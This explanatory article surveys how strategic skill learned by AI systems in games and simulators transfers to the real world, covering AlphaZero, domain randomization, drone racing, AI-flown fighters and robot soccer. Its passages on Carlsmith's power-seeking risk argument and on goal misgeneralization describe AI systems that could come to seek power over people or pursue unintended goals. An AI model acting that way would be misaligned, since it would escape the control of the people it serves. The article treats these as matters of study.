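# Transfer of strategic competence from simulated game worlds to the real world

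## What strategic competence is and what its transfer would mean

Strategic competence is skill at planning ahead, forming and breaking coalitions, and gaining and using resources when other agents respond. AI systems have acquired a good deal of it in games and simulations. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals at the board game Go, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts this match and describes similar advances in poker and the video game StarCraft. Transfer is the use of such skill outside the setting where the system learned it, such as in a factory, a market, or a negotiation with people. How much skill transfers matters to engineers and to the argument that AI systems could come to seek power over people, since that argument concerns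 strategy in the real world.

### Reinforcement learning in a game of tic-tac-toe

Most of these programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. This number is called the reward. For example, a program playing crosses in tic-tac-toe could receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a move based on what it has observed, which here is the marks on the grid.

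One way to build a policy is to keep a table with an entry for every possible position, each entry an estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the rest at 0.5. On most turns the program moves to whichever reachable position has the highest entry. Now and then it moves at random, since otherwise it would never learn about positions it underrates. After each ordinary move it corrects the entry for the position it has just left:

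V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the earlier position, S′ is the later one, and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If the earlier entry is 0.5, the later one is 0.7 and α is 0.1, the earlier entry rises to 0.52. Over many games, the high value of a won position spreads back to the positions that lead to it. The program ends up setting traps several moves deep without having been given a definition of a trap.

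A program that learns by playing many games needs an opponent that is always available, and a simulator supplies one. In tic-tac-toe, the simulator keeps track of the grid, enforces the rules and chooses the opponent's moves. A simulated grid is as good as a paper one, so the simulator can only get the opponent wrong. If the simulated opponent overlooks threats, the learning program will learn to set risky traps that a careful person would punish.

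In self-play the program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as the program does. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop. A neural network replaces the table. From a position it computes a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

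(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games. AlphaZero started with random parameters and learned from no human games. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

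### Planning, coalitions and resources

Tic-tac-toe exercises only planning, because it has no allies to win over and no resources to gather. Richer games differ in what they demand, and people can define strategic skill in several ways even for a single game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on people, engines and language models, starts from the observation that the field has no single scale for strategic reasoning, since researchers disagree about which components to examine and what evidence to accept. Three parts of strategic competence matter for transfer.

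Planning means choosing an action for its later effects, taking into account how others will respond. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chess position in which most players would press an attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only one that kept the advantage. A manufacturer does something comparable when it builds a plant ahead of demand, hoping to keep a rival out of the market.

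The standard game for coalitions is Diplomacy, in which players play European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate, then reveal their troop movements simultaneously. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes the essence of the game as forming and betraying alliances to control territory. Diplomacy is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that players must still negotiate coalitions. Two players can gain together at the expense of a third. Political parties use the same skill when they bargain over a government after an election and leave it when a better partner appears.

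Resource control is central to StarCraft II. Each player's workers gather basic resources, which the player uses to acquire more units, buildings and technologies. These in turn open up further resources (Google DeepMind, 2019). A player has to run this economy while directing individual units in battle. A shopkeeper faces a similar problem when dividing limited cash between stock, wages and price cuts while a competitor across the street does the same.

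A good result in a game that demands all three does not show which of them the system has. Cicero, a Meta agent that plays Diplomacy in ordinary English, scored more than twice the human average in an online league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that the original work left unclear whether this result came from Cicero's conversation or its strategic model. Anyone hoping to use Cicero as a negotiator would need to know which it was.

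### Measuring what is lost outside the simulator

A simulator-trained policy may do worse in the world than it could. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, call the shortfall the sim-to-real gap and define it, in words, as

Gap = V(best possible policy, real world) − V(simulator-trained policy, real world)

where V is the total reward a policy can expect over one episode, a complete run of the task such as a single game. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) adopts the same measure. Researchers also use the phrase more loosely for the mismatch between simulator and world, which is the cause of the loss and not its size.

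Both terms of the formula refer to the real world, so the simulator score is not part of it. Suppose a tic-tac-toe program trains by self-play until every game ends in a draw, then plays a child who often blunders. The best possible policy against this child would win nine games in ten, but the trained program avoids risky traps and wins six. Its win rate has risen from 0 to 0.6, which still leaves a gap of 0.3. Against an adult who never errs, no policy can win, so if draws and losses both count as 0, the gap is zero however badly the program plays. A fall in score after leaving the simulator is therefore not the same as a gap, and a steady score does not prove that the gap is small.

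The definition is clear but hard to apply to strategy. Nobody knows the value of the best possible policy for running a particular company, so an experimenter has to compare the system with something observable, such as the results of skilled people. Chen and colleagues also assume, for their proofs, that the real world matches a simulator under one setting of unknown quantities such as friction or wind speed. That assumption seems fair for a robot arm, but it is much bolder for a market, where people change their behaviour once they notice a new competitor.

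How much practice the system gets in the new setting also makes a large difference. In zero-shot transfer it gets no further training there, so the tic-tac-toe program plays the stranger with its table frozen. In adaptation it improves from experience there, for instance by correcting the table over fifty games with the same stranger. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes zero-shot to mean "zero practice shots" and contrasts this with research that allows several episodes of adjustment.

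The two can overlap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that under a zero-shot test, any useful adaptation has to happen within a single episode. A policy with memory can do this. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy trained by domain randomization (training across many varied versions of a simulator) can use its memory to identify which version it is in and adjust its behaviour. This narrow kind of adaptation may matter most for strategy, because mergers and coalition negotiations rarely allow a second attempt.

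### A policy, a method, or a lesson for people

Transfer can mean that a trained policy works in a new setting, that a training method works on a new problem, or that people learn something from a system. With tic-tac-toe, the first would be using the finished table to play strangers in a café. The second would be using the same correction rule to fill a new table for Connect Four. The third would be someone becoming a better player by watching the program.

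Only the training method carried over between games in AlphaZero, which is often cited as a general game player. Silver and colleagues trained separate instances for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), each from random parameters, using the same learning rule and network design and almost the same settings. In 100-game matches, the chess instance lost no games to Stockfish, and the shogi instance lost eight to the champion program Elmo. The chess instance never played shogi and could hardly have done so, because each network encodes positions and moves according to the rules of its own game. For example, shogi players may drop captured pieces back onto the board, and a chess network has no output for such a move.

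Researchers have since applied the method beyond board games. Google DeepMind (2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing, into a single-player game. Its agent, AlphaTensor, started with no knowledge of existing algorithms, rediscovered famous ones and then found faster ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach to proofs. The system, AlphaProof, chooses steps in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof, and loses one point of reward per step, which favours short proofs. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

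Hubert and colleagues trained a new network for AlphaProof instead of reusing one trained on games. They pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then tuned it on some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs before starting the AlphaZero-style loop. Every chess game starts from the same position, so self-play can reach all the others from there, but mathematics has no universal starting point. The team therefore created starting points by translating about a million problems in ordinary language into around 80 million formal ones.

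The finished network carried over to problems it had not trained on, though these were still Lean problems. For the hardest ones, Hubert and colleagues trained the system further on variants of each problem. This raised the share of problems solved on two test sets by 15 percentage points over a long search without this training.

Hubert and colleagues attribute the success of this family of systems to large-scale interaction with an environment that can verify results. Proofs and chess games can both be checked exactly with very little computation, but no comparable check exists for a corporate strategy. The reuse of AlphaZero's method is therefore good evidence about problems that have an exact, fast simulator, and weak evidence about other problems. It is almost no evidence about whether a policy learned in a game can work outside that game.

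People can also learn from game-playing programs. Plaat, in a book whose preface dates from 2020, reports that Go players study AlphaGo's games for ideas. Schut and colleagues tested this kind of learning in chess. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity underlying its plans. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games, then picked chess positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first attempted puzzles based on these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15, or from 25% to 47% overall.

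Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four grandmasters, and all of them had the lesson, so there was no comparison group. They may simply have begun to look for stranger moves. Answers were also judged correct if they agreed with AlphaZero. Still, the grandmasters evidently learned something from the program. *AI Finds A Way (2026)* records a similar case in coalition play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to develop Cicero, took up ideas from Diplodocus, a Meta agent for the version of the game without conversation. Experienced players had usually avoided those strategies.

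In all these cases, people made the transfer. A grandmaster who learns from AlphaZero to value a quiet queen move may see an analogy with business, but AlphaZero's chess network still plays only chess. Reusing a method or teaching a human does not show that a trained policy would work in a new setting.

### Planning without strategic awareness

A policy that did carry over might still involve no grasp of what power is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes agentic planning from strategic awareness. Agentic planning requires a system to have objectives, use a model of the world to make plans that serve them, and carry those plans out. The system is also strategically aware if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, such a system could answer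 questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could. It would also have to use the same models when it makes its plans, so a program that merely writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify.

In April 2021, Carlsmith counted DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. MuZero learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan. He judged that AlphaGo lacked strategic awareness because its models covered only the Go board. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, carried out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he considered it an open question whether it did anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions.

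The tic-tac-toe table helps explain that last verdict, which may look odd for a program that ran an economy and fought a war. A program with such a table sets traps several moves deep although it never looks beyond its next move, because the numbers in the table reflect the results of earlier games. Skilled play alone therefore cannot show whether a system plans. The difference probably matters for transfer, since a planner with a correct model of a new setting can work out new moves, while stored responses suit only situations like the ones that produced them. Carlsmith lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

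### Ngo's argument and Drexler's alternative

Could training in a simulated world produce competence in the real one? The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that it could, and his case does not depend on the simulation being realistic. He contrasts systems that developers optimise for each task separately with systems that handle new tasks by generalising from earlier experience, and he treats these as two ends of a spectrum. His main example is the job of chief executive. In numbered form the argument runs:

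1. A chief executive sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each task depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, governments, and how all of these will change over decades.
2. These variables are so broad that simulating them to produce training data on a large scale seems virtually impossible.
3. Real chief executives are too few to learn from. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.
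4. So direct training is unlikely to be the first route to an AI system that does the job better than people.
5. An agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world, even one very different from ours, may acquire planning and learning skills that let it adapt quickly to real tasks.
6. Humans did something similar. Evolution shaped their abilities in an ancestral environment very unlike the modern economy, and some of them become good chief executives with little further training.
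7. The likelier route is therefore to train on other tasks with plentiful data and rely on the skills to generalise.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which Ngo qualifies with "may". Because the premise is about adaptation, a game-trained agent that failed on its first day in an office would not refute it, but one that had not improved after a year would be strong evidence against it.

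The human precedent in the sixth premise supports less than it first appears to, because the ancestral environment was the real world, with real physics and other humans as allies and rivals. Ngo considers the related worry that general intelligence required some special feature of that environment, such as a social arms race, and answers that developers could recreate most such features in artificial training. That may be so, but it leaves open which features a simulated world must have, and "very different from ours" then needs a limit.

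Ngo expects task-by-task training to go far wherever data are plentiful. He thinks it will produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalisation does, and will possibly automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He does not rule out that a huge effort could directly train an AI chief executive. According to Ngo, Eric Drexler goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence* and argues that the task-based approach will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo is sceptical of this. The dispute depends largely on the second and third premises, that is, on whether the broadest jobs will always lack the simulators and examples that direct training needs. If Drexler is right, AI systems could become formidable strategists in the real world without any trained policy transferring from its game, as long as the training method kept working on new problems.

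## How skills cross from simulator to machine in robotics

Robotics has the clearest cases of a trained policy, not just a training method, working outside the simulator where it learned. Roboticists use simulators because learning programs need millions of attempts, while real robots are slow and break. But every simulator of a physical machine is inaccurate in some way. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the AI company OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm. The simulator treated the fingers and block as rigid and applied force directly to the finger joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons. The team expected a policy trained only in that simulator to do badly on the real hand, so they trained theirs in many slightly different simulators.

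### Domain randomization step by step

This method is domain randomization. With the hand as an example, the steps are:

1. Choose the settings that matter for the task and that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction of the block, the strength of the motors or the delay before a command takes effect.
2. Set a range for each. The OpenAI team measured what it could and centred many of the ranges on the measured values.
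3. At the start of each training episode, draw a random value for every setting and keep those values until the episode ends. Each draw amounts to a new simulator.
4. Train one policy on all the episodes. The policy receives observations, such as the positions of the fingertips, but never the values drawn.
5. Install the finished policy on the real machine, with no further training.

Some of the ranges were wide:

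| Setting | Range, as a share of the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Force of the motors | 75% to 150% |
| Damping of the joints | 30% to 300% |

The team also added noise to the observations and gave the block small random pushes, which stood in for effects the simulator left out.

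Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return over all these settings. Let ξ be the list of settings, p the distribution from which training draws them, and V(π, ξ) the total reward that policy π can expect in one episode under ξ. The objective is then

maximise over π:  E_{ξ∼p} [ V(π, ξ) ]

Because this objective is an average, training can sacrifice performance under rare settings to improve it under common ones. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) calls such an objective risk-neutral, in contrast to the risk-sensitive objectives that some other researchers use to make policies more robust. The formula doesn't include the real world, so the engineer is betting that the real machine behaves like one of the simulators in the collection.

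### Two levers and the value of memory

A small example helps show when this bet works. Suppose a machine has two levers, and a hidden setting determines which one gives a reward of 1 per press. The player gets ten presses. In training, the left lever gives the reward in half of the episodes and the right lever in the other half.

A policy without memory cannot use the results of earlier presses, so it can do no better than a fixed guess. If it always presses left, it earns either 10 or 0 points, an average of 5. A policy with memory can press left once to test the lever. If the lever gives a reward, the policy stays there and earns 10. If not, it switches and earns 9. Its average is 9.5, half a point less than that of a policy given the setting at the start.

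| Policy | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Average in training | Only a third lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Press left, then stay or switch | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Full knowledge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The advantage of memory grows with the length of the episode. Over 1,000 presses, the fixed guess loses 500 points on average compared with full knowledge, while the policy with memory still loses only half a point because it tests only once.

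In the last column, the real machine has a third lever that never appeared in training and is the only one that gives a reward. The policy with memory presses left, gets no reward, and then presses right nine times, also without reward, because nothing in training rewarded it for looking further. Memory helps a policy only by letting it work out which of its training worlds it is in, so it doesn't help in a world outside that set.

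### When transfer works without real data

Chen and colleagues prove general versions of these observations. They study the policy that earns the highest average reward across a set of simulators, with no training on the real machine. In their main proofs, the hidden setting changes how the world responds to actions, but they say the results extend easily to hidden rewards like those of the levers. Transfer succeeds under three conditions, where success means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

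The scheme assumes that the real world matches one of the simulators, which rules out the third lever. It could vary the rules of a game or the behaviour of simulated people instead of friction, but, as noted earlier, the assumption is much riskier when people are involved.

Mistakes must also be reversible. Chen and colleagues require that the agent can get from any situation to any other within an average of D steps. If pressing the wrong lever jammed the machine for good, a test would do as much harm as a wrong guess, and even a policy with memory would average 5. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, the worst possible rate. A robot arm can nearly always move back to where it was, but a bankrupt company or a negotiator who has betrayed an ally often cannot recover, so this condition may be the hardest to meet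 in strategic settings.

The remaining condition applies to continuous ranges, such as when friction can take any value between two limits. The chance of drawing exactly the real value is then zero, so training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to reality, and the policy's score must change only gradually across such simulators.

For a set of M simulators and an episode of H steps, the bound has the form

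Gap ≤ K · D · √( M³ H log(MH) )

where K is a constant and the gap is the sim-to-real gap defined earlier. Because H is under a square root, an episode four times as long has a bound only slightly more than twice as large, so the loss per step roughly halves. More candidate simulators make the bound worse, since the policy has more possibilities to tell apart. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in its response to at least one action, as the two levers do, the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of H. If they can be arbitrarily similar, then in the worst case every policy must lose an amount of the order of √(DMH).

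At its core, the proof compares the trained policy with a simple one that first works out which simulator it is in and then plays as well as possible. If the simple policy never loses more than c compared with full knowledge, the trained policy's average loss is also at most c, because it has the highest average reward of all policies. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in any single simulator is at most M times c. With the levers, testing first loses at most 1, so the trained policy loses at most 2 whichever lever gives the reward.

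The general formula is much looser. For two levers and ten presses, with K and D both set to 1, it limits the loss to about 15.5, although a player can lose at most 10. The formula is more useful for identifying what transfer depends on than for predicting how well a particular robot will do. Without randomization, the policy may never have trained under the real setting, and without memory it cannot infer which setting it faces.

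### The OpenAI hand

OpenAI's experiments had already shown that both variation in the simulator and memory in the policy matter. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many requested rotations the real hand completed in a row. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one rotation or completed 50 rotations. In ten trials each, a policy trained with all the variations had a median of 13 rotations, one trained without variation in the physics had 2, and one trained in the plain simulator had 0. Policies without memory had medians of 3 or 3.5, depending on the design, but the team tested these at a different time, and repairs kept changing the hand.

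The policy seems to have used its memory much as the lever player does. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict, correctly in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A ball was something like a third lever for the hand. The team tried one briefly and got no more than a few rotations in a row, which they suggest may be because they had not varied any of the settings that govern rolling.

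Robustness required much more training. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience in the plain simulator, and reaching the same level with all the variations took about 100. The robustness was also incomplete, since the policy that managed a median of 13 rotations on the real hand managed 50 in simulation, though that drop is not itself the sim-to-real gap. One of the ten real trials reached 50, so the hardware evidently allowed much better results than the median.

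*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced the manually set ranges with ranges that widen automatically. Training starts with a single simulator based on measurements of the real hand. Periodically, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it moves the edge outwards by a small step if their average is above an upper threshold, or back in if it is below a lower one. This keeps the training conditions within what the policy can just about handle.

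On the block task, the team trained one policy with manually set ranges and another with automatic widening, for about two weeks each. In simulation, they averaged almost the same number of rotations, 42.5 and 40.5. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3, so the simulation scores were a poor guide to which policy would transfer. A much longer run with automatic widening reached a median of 42 rotations on the real hand.

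The Rubik's cube was harder, and training took the equivalent of 13,000 years. In ten trials with a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angles of its faces, the best policy got through half of a full scramble six times and all of it twice. When cameras had to supply the angles, it got halfway twice and never finished. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy, a neural network, only learned to carry them out, so the result is evidence about dexterity, not planning.

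"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" provides evidence that a policy can adapt without further training. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand gradually sped up to about 4 seconds per flip of the cube, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than its first flip. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent. The network's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from what the policy held in memory.

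### Fitting the ranges to real data

Wider ranges helped the hand, but Chebotar and colleagues found that ranges can be too wide. One of their robots had to put a peg hanging from a rope into a hole. With very wide ranges, many of the simulated tasks were impossible because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short. Such cases can prevent a policy from learning at all, and wide ranges can also make it overcautious.

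The two findings are compatible because automatic widening stops when the policy begins to fail, before impossible tasks can fill the training. Akkaya and colleagues also found that wider fixed ranges slowed learning for policies trained from scratch. In theory, too, ranges can be too wide. For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues' bound divides the loss c by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Ranges that extend far beyond what is plausible reduce that probability and so weaken the guarantee.

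Chebotar and colleagues therefore start with moderate ranges and correct them using a few runs on the real robot. They train a policy, run it on the robot and in simulation, and compare the recorded movements. They then adjust the distribution of settings to reduce the mismatch, in small steps so that the comparison remains valid, and train again. One robot learned to open a cabinet drawer and another learned the peg task, each with very few real trials. The researchers did not need to measure the rope's thickness or stiffness, because the method only has to make the movements match.

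Another option is to fit the ranges to existing recordings before training begins. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses this approach. Each recording consists of a situation s, an action a and the situation s′ that followed. The method looks for the distribution of settings under which the recordings are most likely:

maximise over p:  Σ log E_{ξ∼p} [ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

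Here P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with settings ξ assigns to what happened, and the sum runs over all recordings. If p is a normal distribution, its centre converges on the true settings and its spread shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate. In Chen and colleagues' terms, enough data will put more than half the probability close to reality, which would keep the main part of the loss below 2c.

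The proof assumes that the simulator's behaviour changes smoothly with its settings, that the search stays within known limits, and that no recorded event is practically impossible under the candidate distributions. It also assumes that the recordings are informative. In the two-lever example, a record of one press is enough to identify the lever that pays, since exactly one does. If the recordings are uninformative, as when nobody presses a lever, the method can only narrow the settings down to those that fit the recordings equally well. If the real world lies outside the simulator family, the method converges on the best fit within that family, and more recordings cannot add a feature that all its simulators lack, such as a third lever.

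### Drone racing against champions

Turning a block involves no opponent, so it doesn't test the responses to other agents that strategic competence requires. Drone racing at least involves a rival. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The drones were alike in weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

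Swift learned to fly in simulation in 50 minutes on a single workstation. Its designers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured how the drone's movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added those errors to the simulator and trained the policy a little longer. A rival policy, trained instead with randomized drone physics (domain randomization), could not complete a lap in simulated tests with realistic errors. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because the rival had no real data. When they gave the alternative policies the same data on sensing errors, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

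Swift's policy received the drone's position and motion, the location of the next gate and its own previous command, but nothing about the other drone. Human pilots can slow down to avoid a crash when they have a clear lead and take more risks when they are behind, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. Swift therefore carried piloting skill into the real world, including the choice of a racing line through several gates, but its policy never included the tactical skill of adjusting risk to the opponent's position.

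TU Delft, the Dutch university that built the next winning drone, points out that Swift also raced in conditions its designers controlled. Such control matters for transfer. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena fitted with measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking. The organisers designed the 11-gate course and supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the TU Delft drone that won the event for AI teams and then a knockout tournament against human pilots, in which it beat three former world champions.

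Here, transfer to the real drone relied mainly on domain randomization. The team varied most of the physical settings by 30% to 50% and trained a small network that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Lap times in simulation closely matched the real ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

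The knockout results are less decisive than the title suggests. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but neither human opponent recorded a time, and neither side recorded one in the final. The drone was clearly fast, though, since the three champions' best time in the tournament was 19.71 seconds. When four autonomous drones raced at once, it came third, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to its inability to avoid collisions. Like Swift, it had no awareness of its rivals.

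The rules stayed fixed, with the same gates in the same order on every lap, and the drone's team handled much of the adjustment to the new venue. During the competition, they trained several networks, from cautious to aggressive. After a crash or repair, they first flew the drone with one of the safer networks and used images from that flight to correct the camera angles. Because nobody was on board, they could accept crashes in order to fly faster.

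The next season, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final in January 2026, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. According to DroneDJ (2026), they were tied at four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover. Three years earlier, Kaufmann and colleagues had noted the same weakness in Swift, which had never trained to continue after a crash, whereas human pilots often can if the drone still flies.

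### AI pilots in fighter aircraft

Air combat depends much more on the opponent, since the value of a turn depends on where the other aircraft is and where it can go next. In August 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program would lose two advantages in a real aircraft. The simulator gave it exact information about its opponent, and it favoured head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules prohibit because of the danger of collision.

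DARPA's next step was the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, which announced the flights in April 2024, said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The agents flew first from defensive positions, then from offensive ones, and finally met the other aircraft nose to nose. They had to follow the safety rules that apply to human pilots in training. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

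These flights show that agents can use a tactical skill learned in simulation to fly a real aircraft against a person who is reacting to them. DARPA published no record of wins and losses, so it is unclear how much of the skill survived the transfer. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the transfer involved a good deal of human correction and was not a single zero-shot test.

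In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an AI agent in another kind of combat, beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. They must get into a position to fire without giving the opponent a better shot, and judge when to turn away. The agent, Centaur, from the German defence company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur steered the aircraft and signalled when to fire, but a human pilot was on board and the exercise involved no live weapons. Saab reported success but no win rate, so these flights also show that transfer is possible but not how well it works.

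### Robot soccer learned by self-play

Of these contests, soccer comes closest to the self-play that produced AlphaZero. In September, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reported that the robotics company had trained a humanoid robot to play by competing with recent versions of itself in simulation. The only objective was to score. The simulated player could barely walk at first, but it learned to get up after a fall, and then to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company moved the policy to a real humanoid after 140 years of simulated play and challenged the robot to a match.

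Unlike the racing drones, this policy learned behaviour that only makes sense in response to an opponent. The robot shields the ball by keeping its body between the ball and a particular rival, although the designers gave no separate reward for doing so. This suggests that self-play can produce simple tactics that work on a physical robot. *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* (Takahashi, 2026) also reports passing and coordination in early games with four players, but does not specify whether the players were simulated or physical.

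The evidence is still thin. Skild AI published videos but no scores, match counts or fall rates, and described no safeguards for people near the robot. The company believes the approach will extend to construction sites, factories and homes. Unlike soccer, these settings have no score that a computer can easily check, and the people in them are not trying to win the same game.

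## What happens to game-trained agents when the rules change

The racing drones and the soccer-playing humanoid faced the same rules in the real world as in training. Outside games, rules often change, as when a government alters a tax, a customer rewrites a contract, or a new rival undercuts existing prices. An agent trained in a single game has never faced such a change, so we can't predict from its training how it will respond.

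### Why one game leaves so much open

Training ranks policies only by the score they earn in the training game. Suppose ten situations never come up there, and each allows three moves. Then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies play the training game identically and differ only in those ten situations. With G as the training game and G′ as a changed one,

V(π₁, G) = V(π₂, G) does not imply V(π₁, G′) = V(π₂, G′)

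Factors other than the reward, such as the network's design and its random starting parameters, determine which of these policies the learning program ends up with. The agent may keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization), or it may lose the skill.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. One policy might keep the paddle under the ball, while another might memorise which button to press for each screen image. Both can score perfectly, but if a designer raises the paddle by a few pixels, the images no longer match the ones the second policy memorised.

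In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard reinforcement learning program on Breakout, then altered the game and allowed no further training. With the paddle slightly higher, the program averaged about 0.6 points per game. Their own system, which learned explicit rules of cause and effect, averaged about 41. That system had the advantage of receiving a list of objects instead of raw pixels, but the standard program had clearly not learned to keep the paddle under the ball.

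Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety it takes to prevent such memorising. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games with practically unlimited computer-generated levels. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and badly on new ones. This gap narrowed as the training sets grew, but in some games it closed only at around 10,000 levels.

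In many of the games, the training score also rose once the training set was large enough, even though there was more to memorise. At that point, a general skill probably becomes easier to learn than thousands of separate solutions. An earlier study by Cobbe's group found substantial overfitting (learning the training examples instead of the general skill) in CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen, when agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting even at 16,000.

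A new Procgen level changes the layout and scenery but keeps the rules. The curves therefore measure an easier kind of transfer than coping with a new tax or a new rival, and even this easier kind took thousands of examples.

### The limits on OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

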